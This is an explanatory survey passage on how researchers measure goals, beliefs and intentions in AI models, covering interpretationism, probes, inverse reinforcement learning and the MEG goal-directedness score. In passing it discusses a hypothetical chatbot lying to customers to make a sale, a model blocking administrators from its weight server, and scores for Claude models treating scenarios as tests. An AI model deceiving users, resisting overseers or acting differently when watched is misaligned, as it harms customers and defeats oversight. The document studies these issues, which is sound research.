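# Measuring goals, beliefs and intentions in trained AI models

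## What it would mean to measure a goal, a belief or an intention

Researchers and companies often write that an AI model wants to avoid shutdown, believes it is being tested, or meant to mislead a user. Each statement attributes a mental state to a neural network, and researchers are increasingly trying to turn such attributions into numbers that anyone with access to the network could compute. They borrow concepts from the philosophy of mind and methods from statistics and computer science, and they do not always mean the same thing by the same word.

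Suppose a customer asks an airline's chatbot whether a ticket is refundable. The chatbot says it is, but under the airline's rules it isn't, and the customer buys the ticket and loses the money. If the model behind the chatbot believed the ticket was refundable, the answer was an error. If it believed the ticket was non-refundable and answered as it did to mislead the customer, the answer was a lie. If it also wanted the sale and lied to get it, most people would call the exchange manipulation. The model may also have had no view on refunds and just produced a sentence that sounds like airline customer service. The customer sees the same words in every case, but the remedy depends on which case it is. Supplying the refund rules would correct an error, whereas a model that lied already had the right information.

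Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that evaluators of harmful AI behaviour also presuppose beliefs when they define and measure deception. Everyday conversation presupposes beliefs too. Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing* that people ask questions because they want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it.

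### Goals, beliefs and intentions

Philosophers group these states together as propositional attitudes, meaning mental states directed at a claim about the world. One person may believe that the bridge is red while another wants it to be red; the claim is the same and the attitude differs. (The philosopher David Chalmers, whose proposal The Decoder describes, would have researchers interpret AI systems in terms of such attitudes.)

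A belief is the attitude of taking a claim to be true, and it can come in degrees. A goal is an outcome that a system is disposed to bring about, given what it believes. Philosophers more often write "desire", which also covers idle wishes. Each definition depends on the other. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) quotes Robert Stalnaker, who defines desiring something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. A single action therefore never determines either the belief or the goal behind it. The chatbot's answer fits a belief that the ticket is refundable and a goal of informing the customer as well as it fits a belief that the ticket is non-refundable and a goal of selling it. To measure one attitude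 from behaviour, a researcher has to assume something about the other or gather enough varied behaviour to determine both.

An intention is a commitment to bring about an outcome by acting. It differs from a desire, since people want many things that they never set out to get, and from foresight. A dentist who drills a tooth foresees pain but does not intend it, because the plan would still succeed if the patient felt nothing. A torturer intends the pain, so his plan would fail without it. Similarly, if a chatbot aims only to end conversations quickly, and its network represents the fact that its quick answer will leave the customer with a false belief, the chatbot foresees the false belief without intending it. This distinction helps predict what a model will do when a true answer would end the conversation just as fast. The chatbot would have no reason to prefer the false answer, but a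 model that intends to mislead the customer would keep looking for ways to do so.

### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. A large language model is a network that takes in a text, the prompt, and returns a probability for each word or piece of a word that might come next. A program picks one of the likelier candidates, adds it to the text and runs the network again. The network converts each word into a long list of numbers and revises that list, layer after layer, based on the words before it. These numbers, called activations, last only while the network processes a particular input, whereas the weights stay fixed after training.

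Goldstein and Levinstein describe two main phases of training. Developers first adjust the network's weights so that it predicts existing text more accurately, then adjust them further so that it is more likely to produce responses that human or AI raters judge to be good. The training distribution is the range of inputs the network receives during training, with the frequency of each. Two different goals can produce identical behaviour on inputs within that range but different behaviour outside it.

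A policy is the rule, possibly random, that maps a system's inputs to its actions. A language model's actions are the text it outputs and any commands that text triggers in other software. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of the system or its environment, made to see what else changes. Rewording a prompt and overwriting an activation are both interventions.

### Interpretationism

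According to interpretationism, a system has the beliefs and desires that best predict and make sense of its behaviour, so the chatbot believed the ticket was refundable if that belief is among them. The most familiar version is Daniel Dennett's. To predict a chess computer's next move, one can ignore its circuits and program, assume that it wants to win and knows the position, and work out what a rational player would do. Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance, and he held that any system whose behaviour it reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense. Donald Davidson started from language. He argued that an interpreter of a wholly unfamiliar speaker has to work out meanings and beliefs together, and can do so only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right and mostly consistent. David Lewis framed the problem in the way that most resembles measurement. He asked how one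 could solve for a person's beliefs, desires and meanings given all the physical facts about that person, subject to constraints such as rough rationality.

The common core, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) state it in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, is that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that the system need not be conscious or intelligent, and that no particular part of it need correspond to any particular belief. "What Does ChatGPT Want?" (2025), by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, applies the view to language models with prediction as the test. In the wording that Smolin and Wilder quote, a system's actions must be "predicted sufficiently well by the hypothesis that it is rational" and has the attitudes in question. Goldstein and Lederman deny that such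 beliefs are merely "as if" beliefs. Goldstein compares them to tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of geology.

"Sufficiently well" is a vague standard. The hypothesis that a thermometer believes the room is at 20 degrees, and wants to display what it believes, predicts the reading perfectly. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) addresses this problem with William Child's distinction between pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one, and supplemented interpretationism, which adds background conditions. It concludes that every viable version counts language agents (systems that use a language model to plan and act) as having beliefs and desires, and that many versions count simpler systems too. For measurement, a natural fix is to ask how much better the psychological hypothesis predicts than a simpler rival does. This rules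 out the thermometer, because physics predicts its reading just as well.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure that language models pass. They do not object that the models only produce text, since a person limited to text could still have beliefs and desires. They cite experiments with economic games in which one version of ChatGPT proposed more generous splits of money after first playing the side that accepts or rejects a split. This looks like strategy, but the earlier text in the prompt could also have influenced the offers in a cruder way. They find stronger evidence in coding agents, which divide an objective into steps, write and test code, and change their approach when a test fails.

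Goldstein and Levinstein also raise several doubts about this. Agents get their goals from a user's instructions, start each session without memory of the last, and are influenced by training, hidden instructions and user requests all at once, with no clear ranking among them. Getting a goal from someone else seems a weak reason to deny that an agent has it, since employees also take on goals because someone asks them to. The missing ranking is more serious, and it contributes to instability, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the gravest threat. A small change in a prompt's wording can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and a system whose behaviour depends so heavily on phrasing is hard to describe as pursuing anything.

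They sketch two replies. The first is that each conversation may produce a separate agent, so that the instance (the model together with the particular text in its context window) that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another instance wrote the day before. Models would then still have goals and beliefs, but safety testing would be less reliable, because a goal found in one instance may be absent from the next. The second is that the model may have one stable goal throughout, such as pleasing the user, and its contradictory statements are evidence of lying rather than of a lack of beliefs. That could be true, but without an independent way to find out what the model believes, this reply could be used to explain away any inconsistency.

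### Representationalism

Representationalism would provide that independent access. On this view, which Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske defended, having a belief requires an internal state that carries the belief's content and helps cause behaviour. The two views differ on Ned Block's imaginary machine, which stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation and only looks replies up. Its behaviour warrants interpreting it as a believer, but nothing inside it represents the world in the way beliefs are supposed to.

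Goldstein and Levinstein collect five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. The internal state should carry information about the world, cause behaviour, take part in recognisable reasoning, share the structure of what it represents, and result from some process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five. Their main example is a model that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Li's team then trained probes, separate classifiers that take the network's activations as input, to predict whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank. The probes had an error rate of 1.7%.

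A probe might predict the board accurately even if the activations hold only the list of moves, because it may have learned enough Othello to work out the board from them. Experimenters can test for this by changing the activations. In Goldstein and Levinstein's simplified illustration, one number in the activations is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is blank and −1 when it is white. An experimenter changes the 1 to −1 and checks whether the model's next move suits the altered board. If it does, the model was using that number, and the information did not come from the probe. Goldstein and Levinstein read experiments of this kind as evidence that models' outputs depend on such internal states.

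A network can represent a claim without believing it. To continue a text that contains the sentence "the ticket is refundable", it must represent the claim whether or not it takes the claim to be true. A belief would need some internal mark of truth that the network uses to select its output, and Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers dispute whether anyone has found one. Instability is a problem here too, because a state that guides behaviour under one prompt but not another hardly functions as a belief. Even so, Goldstein and Levinstein expect the representationalist's question to be the easier one to settle, because researchers can inspect every number inside a network. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* is more doubtful. It describes a method that classes an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention by which of three sets of functions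 it fulfils, and argues that "ecological worries" undermine the tools in standard cases.

### Shanahan's caution

Some writers doubt that this vocabulary applies to AI models at all. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, imagines a woman who asks a friend, and then a chatbot, which country lies south of Rwanda. Both answer "Burundi". The friend understands that a person has asked him something, and he can check his answer by looking it up or arguing about it. The network at the core of the chatbot computes which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argues that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow a certain string of words is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. He doesn't object to people saying that their phone "thinks" they are in the car park, because nobody is misled, but it is easier to forget that this is a figure of speech when talking about a fluent chatbot.

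Goldstein and Levinstein point out that understanding physics would help a network predict the words of a physics textbook. They are answering a related argument, that next-word predictors merely parrot their training data. Knowing what task developers trained a network on is therefore not enough to tell what the network learned in order to do it.

Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, narrows his earlier claim and says he never meant that such systems cannot have beliefs. He was discussing how the word "belief" should be used, and he holds that it applies most naturally to a creature that finds things out and changes what it does as a result. A simple chatbot cannot go and look at a pot to see whether it is full of water. The word needs fewer caveats as a system gains vision, web access, the ability to run code or a robot body. By that standard, the coding agents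 of 2026, which open a file, find a fault and revise their plan, are much closer to the word's natural use than the question-answering system in Shanahan's first paper.

Others remain skeptical, particularly about intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that literal meaning requires certain intentions and that language models cannot plausibly have them.

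### From a concept to a number

Researchers can start measuring before this dispute is settled, but they need an operationalization, a rule for which observations or calculations count as measuring a concept. Temperature is the standard example. Early thermometer makers marked the freezing and boiling points of water on a glass tube and divided the space between them into equal degrees. Mercury and alcohol thermometers made this way agreed at those two points but differed by several degrees in the middle. Both types followed a definite rule, but at most one could be tracking temperature. Physicists made progress by comparing instruments with one another, and eventually with a theory of heat.

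A measure of a goal, belief or intention needs construct validity, psychologists' term for the degree to which a measure tracks the concept it is named after and not something correlated with it. A vocabulary test may rank native speakers roughly by intelligence, but the same test given to recent immigrants mostly ranks them by how long they have spoken the language. Its scores may still be perfectly repeatable within either group.

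AI companies already publish numbers that raise this question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scores transcripts of its tests from 1 to 10 for "evaluation awareness". An investigator with tools for reading the network's internal states reviews each transcript, and a judge assigns the score. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link a concrete choice the model made to its treating the situation as a test. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. The rule is usefully explicit, but the score depends on a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice. To check that opinion, we would need an estimate of how much, and in which direction, the awareness changes what the model does, and cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or none.

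Critics have raised the general form of this worry against research on misaligned AI. They say researchers observe some behaviour, label it with a mental term, and then treat the label as proof of the mental state. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how AI agents trade off honesty, confidentiality and getting a task done, replies that the labels are justified because an observer who attributes a goal to an agent halfway through a run can forecast the second half far better than one who does not. This is an interpretationist's defence, and a fair one for goals that show up over a long stretch of behaviour. It works less well for single moments, such as the one the airline's customer is asking about. The same study concedes that the agents' reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers, fluctuates so much that it is often hard to tell whether an agent held a specific belief at a given point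 or did something intentionally.

Evidence about each attitude can come from behaviour, from internal states or from the response to interventions.

| Notion | Behaviour | Internal states | Response to interventions | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Choices across many situations and the outcomes they favour | Activations that encode a target or the value of an outcome | Does the system find another route when someone blocks the usual one? | What is the system trying to bring about? |
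| Belief | Answers, probability estimates and bets that concern the same claim | Activations that separate claims the model treats as true from the rest | Do answers and choices shift together when someone edits the internal state or supplies new evidence? | What does the system take to be true? |
| Intention | Plans in the reasoning text and the actions that follow | Activations that encode a planned outcome before the action | Does the system still act the same way when the action would no longer produce the outcome? | Which outcomes did the system act in order to produce? |

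## Inferring a goal from what a system does

The standard way to compute a goal from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and a training algorithm searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the reverse problem of finding the reward function from a policy that is assumed to be optimal. One intended use was to learn what reward a natural system is optimising.

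Researchers usually describe the system's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A discount factor sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. The total reward over a run serves as the system's utility function.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Ng and Russell identified the central difficulty, which they called degeneracy: many reward functions make any given policy optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is one example, because every policy then earns the same reward. Less trivial reward functions can also fit the same behavior. A mouse that walks down a corridor to a piece of cheese behaves optimally whether it likes cheese, the square under the cheese, or the far end of corridors in general. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function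 under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. This method selects a single reward function but doesn't guarantee that it is the right one.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same constant to all of them leaves the best policy unchanged. More varied evidence can remove some of the rest. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the near end of the corridor, a mouse that likes cheese and a mouse that likes far ends will go to different ends. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that if a system mixes reward-seeking with randomness in a known way, observing it under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, is enough to recover its reward function up to a constant.

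How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on how the researcher uses the inferred reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied two common models of noisily rational behaviour. If the model is correct and the researcher uses the inferred function only in the environment that produced the data, it ranks all policies in the same order as the true one, so the ambiguity does no harm. If the environment's dynamics or the discount factor changes even slightly, this is no longer guaranteed, and some reward functions that fit the original behaviour equally well differ as much as any two reward functions can. This is a problem for research on AI risk, which usually needs to predict what a system will do in situations where nobody has observed it.

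### Goals and irrationality

So far the observer has known how competent the system is. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person as a pair: a reward function R, and a planner p that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R). Two very different pairs can produce the same one:

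- A mouse loves cheese and always takes the best available action, so it walks to the cheese.
- A mouse hates cheese and always takes the worst available action, so it walks to the cheese.

Testing in new environments doesn't help here, because the two mice will behave the same way in those too. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns the observed policy.

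Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring simpler hypotheses doesn't favour the sensible mouse over the second one, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes two minus signs, which barely lengthen the program. Some absurd pairs are even close to the shortest possible. One combines a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward and a reward function that gives 1 for whatever action the system takes. A program for that pair needs little more than a description of the policy.

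A sensible account of a human being has to contain more than this, such as how much an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that sensible accounts are more complex than absurd ones, and they present this as a conjecture. The problem of the reversed mouse doesn't depend on that conjecture.

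They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about, for example, which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone cannot supply these. People often agree about one another's motives, so they presumably share some of these assumptions. Researchers have to write theirs down, and they usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that a system tends to choose better actions and makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Inferences based on this assumption are fairly sensitive to errors in it. Skalse and Abate show that a researcher can misjudge how noisy the system is and still rank policies correctly, but that any other error in the standard noisy-rationality model can make the ranking wrong.

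### Agents and devices

Inverse reinforcement learning also assigns a goal to everything, including a falling stone. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) instead estimated the probability that a system has a goal at all. Their method expresses Dennett's intentional stance numerically. They describe a device by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. They start with even odds that the system is an agent or a device, then calculate how probable the observed behaviour would be under each description, averaging over many possible devices and several possible goals. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent.

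A test of this method used a triangle that moved around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Under the device description, each move depended on the previous move and whatever was directly in front of the triangle. Under the agent description, the triangle headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as probable under the agent description as under the device description. The method also classified a meandering route to the blue balloon as an agent's, although it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. It classified running in circles and following walls as the behaviour of devices.

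The wall-follower's result is less secure than it looks because the only goals Orseau and colleagues considered were the four balloons. They note that one might be tempted to say that the triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that goal was not on their list, so they could not compare it with the others.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its actions can be predicted well by assuming it is optimising that function. They call this score maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG.

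The running example is a mouse in the middle of a short row of squares. It sees cheese on its left or right, with equal probability, and moves left or right. A causal diagram has three variables: the position of the cheese, the mouse's move, and whether the mouse gets the cheese. The researcher marks the move as a decision and adds a hypothetical utility that depends on the outcome.

The hypothesis "the mouse is optimising for cheese" has to yield a prediction before anyone can score it. If it predicted only perfect behaviour, a single wrong turn would refute it. MacDermott and colleagues therefore allow for every level of competence. For each average utility that some policy can achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves exactly that average, so that its behaviour has no patterns beyond those its level of success requires. They measure randomness by entropy, which is highest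 when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. Together, these policies form the maximum entropy policy set for the utility function.

The score is the predictive success of the best member of that set, compared with random guessing:

MEG(π, U) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(a | s) − log(1/n) ) ]

π is the observed policy, U is the utility function, and m ranges over the maximum entropy policy set. For each decision, s is what the system observes, a is the action it takes, and n is the number of available actions. The sum is over all decisions, and E is the average over the situations and actions that π produces. The term log m(a | s) is close to zero when the system's action has a high probability under m, and strongly negative when that probability is low. Subtracting log(1/n) gives random guessing a value of zero.

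In a Markov decision process, every policy in the set (apart from limiting cases) has the form

m(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

where the sum in the denominator covers all the available actions a′. For a single decision, Q(s, a) is the expected utility of action a in state s. With several decisions it also takes account of the noisy choices that will follow. The number β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the policy is completely random, and as β rises it concentrates on the best actions. Negative values favour the worst ones. Searching the whole set therefore comes down to searching for one number.

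In this example, a mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time, and the utility function assigns +1 to getting the cheese and −1 to missing it. All logarithms are natural.

1. The model predicts a move towards the cheese with probability exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)).
2. It predicts the mouse best when that probability is 0.8. This requires exp(2β) = 4, so β = log 2, or about 0.69.
3. The average log probability of the mouse's moves under this model is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.
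4. Under random guessing it is log 0.5 = −0.69.
5. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

If the model in step 2 instead gave the mouse a 90% chance of going to the cheese, the average in step 3 would fall to −0.54, because the model would assign too little probability to the mouse's wrong turns. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, the best β is infinite, so the model predicts every move with certainty and the score is 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

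The 80% mouse is right four times out of five but gets little more than a quarter of the maximum score. This makes sense if the score is read as a measure of evidence. After ten trials, the perfect mouse's moves are about a thousand times as probable under the cheese hypothesis as under random choice. The 80% mouse's moves are typically only about seven times as probable.

### Fitting the score

For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues find β iteratively. Their program starts with a guess, computes Q by working backwards from the last step, and converts Q into a noisy policy using the formula above. It then compares the average utility of the real policy with that of the model policy, raising β if the real policy's average is higher and lowering β if it is lower. It repeats these steps until the two averages match. As β varies, predictive success has no local maximum below the global one,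 so the search can't settle on the wrong value. When the real policy is perfectly optimal, the best β is infinite, so the program approaches the correct score but never reaches it.

This method needs a utility function to test, and often nobody has one. For example, MacDermott and colleagues describe a content recommender that may be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they test a family of utility functions and report the highest score of any member. The family may contain every function of some chosen target variables, or every function that a neural network of a certain design can compute. In the second case, the program adjusts the network's weights along with β, giving higher utility to states that the real system visits more often than the model does. This search can stop at a local maximum, so its result is only a lower bound on the true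 score.

### What MacDermott and colleagues proved

Multiplying a utility function by any number except zero, or adding a constant, leaves the MEG score unchanged. Earlier methods lack this property. MacDermott and colleagues built MEG from maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe as the most popular version of the technique. Plugging a utility function directly into that method's formula gives the perfect mouse an average log probability of −0.13. Making cheese worth twice as much improves this to −0.018, even though the mouse hasn't changed. MEG avoids the problem because doubling the utility just halves the best β.

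The score ranges from zero, for a completely random policy, to the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. A policy reaches this maximum if it is the only optimal one. Because the maximum rises with the number of decisions and options, raw scores aren't comparable across tasks of different sizes. A score of 5 may be close to the maximum in a short task and far below it in a long one.

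A system scores zero for any utility function that its decisions cannot affect. For example, if the mouse cannot change the weather, it scores zero for goal-directedness towards rain, however it behaves.

Another theorem relates means to ends. If the mouse's decisions affect whether it eats only by affecting its final position, then its score for final position, under the best utility function over positions, must be at least as high as its score for eating. MacDermott and colleagues call such intermediate targets pseudo-terminal goals. An evaluator therefore doesn't have to wait for a distant outcome. A system with a goal for next week must also look goal-directed about tomorrow if its decisions affect next week only through tomorrow's state. However, the evaluator can't tell from the score whether the system cares about tomorrow for its own sake.

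### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, with a cliff along the top row between them. On 30% of moves, wind also pushes it up one square. The reward is +10 for the goal square, −10 for a cliff square and −1 for any other square. For the unknown-utility version, they searched over utility functions computed by a small neural network.

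The first experiment replaced a growing fraction of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. The scores fell as that fraction grew, as a measure of goal-directedness should. With 10% random moves, the score was 2.4 for the true reward function and 26.1 for the best utility function the search found. At 50% the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were below 0.1.

The size of the first drop is more surprising. An optimal policy for the same one-square goal scored 37.8 for the true reward function in the second experiment, so a small amount of randomness removed more than nine-tenths of the score. The reason is probably the assumption of noisy rationality, which makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward unlikely. A policy with random slips steps towards the cliff as readily as it takes a harmless detour. Fitting the slips near the cliff requires a low β, which makes the model's predictions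 poor everywhere. A fitted utility function can reduce the penalty for the cliff, which may be why the other score fell so much less. If so, the known-utility score partly measures whether a system makes the kinds of mistakes that noisy rationality predicts.

The second experiment kept the policies optimal and made the goal easier by extending it from one square to up to four along the top row and the back column.

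| Length of goal region | Score for the true reward function | Best score found for any utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

The score for the true reward function roughly halved, though it rose a little at the last step. When the goal is easy, many policies do well at it, so doing well is weak evidence that a system is pursuing it. The other score hardly moved, because the optimal policy always went to the same nearby part of the goal region. Its behaviour therefore also fitted a narrower utility function that rewards only those squares, and few policies do well on that one. In the first row, the search found a score below the true reward function's 37.8, which can happen because its results are only lower bounds.

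The search can detect strong goal-directedness and still get the goal wrong. When the goal was four squares, its best hypothesis included only the nearer ones. If those were blocked, a system with the four-square goal would go to the remaining squares, but the fitted utility function would not predict this. The experiments were small and ran on a laptop with hand-built policies, but the failure occurs because narrow goals score higher, so it would persist in a larger grid.

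### Where the score misleads

The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher picks. Any policy that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it outputs would not be very insightful. A system that pursues an outcome the researcher left out, however, may score close to zero. They therefore treat the score as the evidence of goals that a particular set of variables provides, and warn that a low score does not show that a system has no goals.

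It is also easy to predict a system's behaviour better than random guessing does. A thermostat that always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm would get the maximum MEG score for keeping the room comfortable, although, as with the thermometer, a simpler explanation predicts its behaviour just as well. Orseau and colleagues, who do compare agents with mechanical rules, place the thermostat on the borderline between the two. A high MEG score therefore distinguishes a system from one that behaves randomly, but doesn't show whether it is planning or just reacting.

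A low score can be equally hard to interpret, because it may reflect a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that language model agents took fewer optimal steps as grids grew larger, obstacles became denser and the goal lay further away. The added difficulty is a more plausible explanation for this decline than a weaker desire to reach the goal.

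MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score covers only the situations the system actually meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. A utility function may also predict well only because it happens to coincide with the true goal in those situations. For example, a game-playing agent in CoinRun had seemed to be after a coin, but it kept running to the end of the level when researchers moved the coin. MacDermott and colleagues suggest computing the score under deliberate changes to the environment, in the spirit of Zachary Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent as a system that adapts to such changes, but they leave this to future work.

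Another obstacle is that an evaluator needs to run many different policies in the environment, so a log of past behaviour is not enough. MacDermott and colleagues also concede that the calculation may be intractable when there are many variables. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose an alternative that takes less computation. They compare the probability of getting a policy by optimising a randomly chosen reward function with the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random, and they train a classifier to estimate the ratio. In toy environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed in the same state. That is quick to check, but a system whose goal is to stay where it is would presumably look aimless.

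The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. Under a utility function that rewards getting the cheese, a mouse that always runs away from it scores 0.69, the same as a mouse that always gets it. MacDermott and colleagues reply that the score measures how unlikely a result is to be an accident, and that one can add a minus sign when a policy does worse than random. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) uses a score that is negative in such cases.

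The minus sign is sensible, but it is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. It assumes that the fleeing mouse hates cheese and is good at avoiding it, and rules out that the mouse loves cheese and is bad at finding it. This is usually right, but it would be wrong about a mouse that loves cheese and has learned to associate the smell with the opposite direction, so inferring even the sign of a goal depends on knowing what the system believes.

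### Objections from Rajcic and Søgaard

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this sort can be objective. They begin with a mouse in a grid with no cheese. Every strategy is equally good at getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They say the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything it cannot influence.

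MacDermott and colleagues' third property answers this, since the score in that grid is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in a footnote but object that it is also the highest score available, which would make all behaviours equally goal-directed. The behaviours are equally goal-directed in that none of them is evidence of a goal.

The same reply covers two variations on the example. In one, a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can do only one thing, so its maximum score is log 1, which is zero. In the other, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The score is zero here too, because when all policies earn the same utility, the maximum entropy policy set contains only the random policy. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on how one formalises "affecting" the utility, although Rajcic and Søgaard think it does.

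However, the measure can't detect a goal that the environment gives the system no chance to act on. Even a mouse that craves cheese scores zero in a grid without any. Adding cheese to the grid solves this, but the same approach works only for goals that somebody has thought of.

The objection about granularity is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger? Would it settle for cream cheese, or for cheese it could eat only tomorrow? Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to tell a goal from the same goal with one more condition attached. In their safety example, a language model tries to block administrators' access to the server that holds its weights. One could describe its goal as keeping administrators out, or as keeping them out until it finishes its current task.

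If two descriptions predict different behaviour in some situation, an evaluator can tell them apart by creating that situation. Here she would let the task finish and see whether the model still blocks access. But she can only test the distinctions she thinks of, and there are always more. The CliffWorld results show that the problem is practical as well as philosophical, because the search ranked a narrower goal above the one the policy was optimal for. The objection therefore still applies to any claim to have found *the* goal of a system. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that one stated goal predicts behaviour better than another across a stated range of tests, which may be all a safety decision needs.

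Rajcic and Søgaard's last example adds a second mouse. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other does, so the causal diagram contains a loop, which the mathematics of these diagrams doesn't allow. If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, which means reasoning about the first mouse's reasoning. Game theory has methods for such cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

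The loop can be avoided by giving each moment its own variable in the diagram, because a mouse can respond only to moves that have already happened. If the second mouse follows a fixed policy, the evaluator can treat it and its memory as part of the environment when scoring the first. MacDermott and colleagues' algorithms need only the ability to run policies in that environment. The difficulty returns when the second mouse learns, or changes its strategy to suit the first. The evaluator then has to find out how it would respond to each policy she tries, and the score holds for that pair of mice and perhaps for no other. The objection still holds in that measurement takes more work and its results may apply less widely, which is a serious problem for AI systems that deal with people and with one another all day.

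Rajcic and Søgaard, who also failed to recover goals from the weights of small networks with a probe, conclude that a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the model an observer applies to it. They accept such scores as tools as long as researchers state their assumptions. An interpretationist could agree with nearly all of this and still call the score objective, because two people who agree on the variables, the environment and the family of utility functions are computing the same quantity, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference will measure the same speed. This comparison slightly overstates the case for MEG. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, but the closest equivalent for sets of variables is the theorem on pseudo-terminal goals, which gives only an inequality and only in special cases.

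## Effort, preferences and consistency in language models

Researchers can tell a language model what to aim for and ask it what it prefers, which they can't do with a simulated mouse in a grid. Some measures of goals rely on these instructions and answers, while other studies measure how consistent a model's mistakes are. People cite all of this work as evidence about whether language models have goals, although the studies measure quite different things.

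### Effort relative to ability

Everitt and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate a lack of effort from a lack of ability by defining goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They compute it as

GD = (R − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

R is the model's average return (total reward) on a task. R_random is the average return of a policy that acts at random, and R_able is the best average return that a policy with the model's abilities could achieve. A score of 1 means the model uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A negative score means it does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the evaluator has underestimated its abilities.

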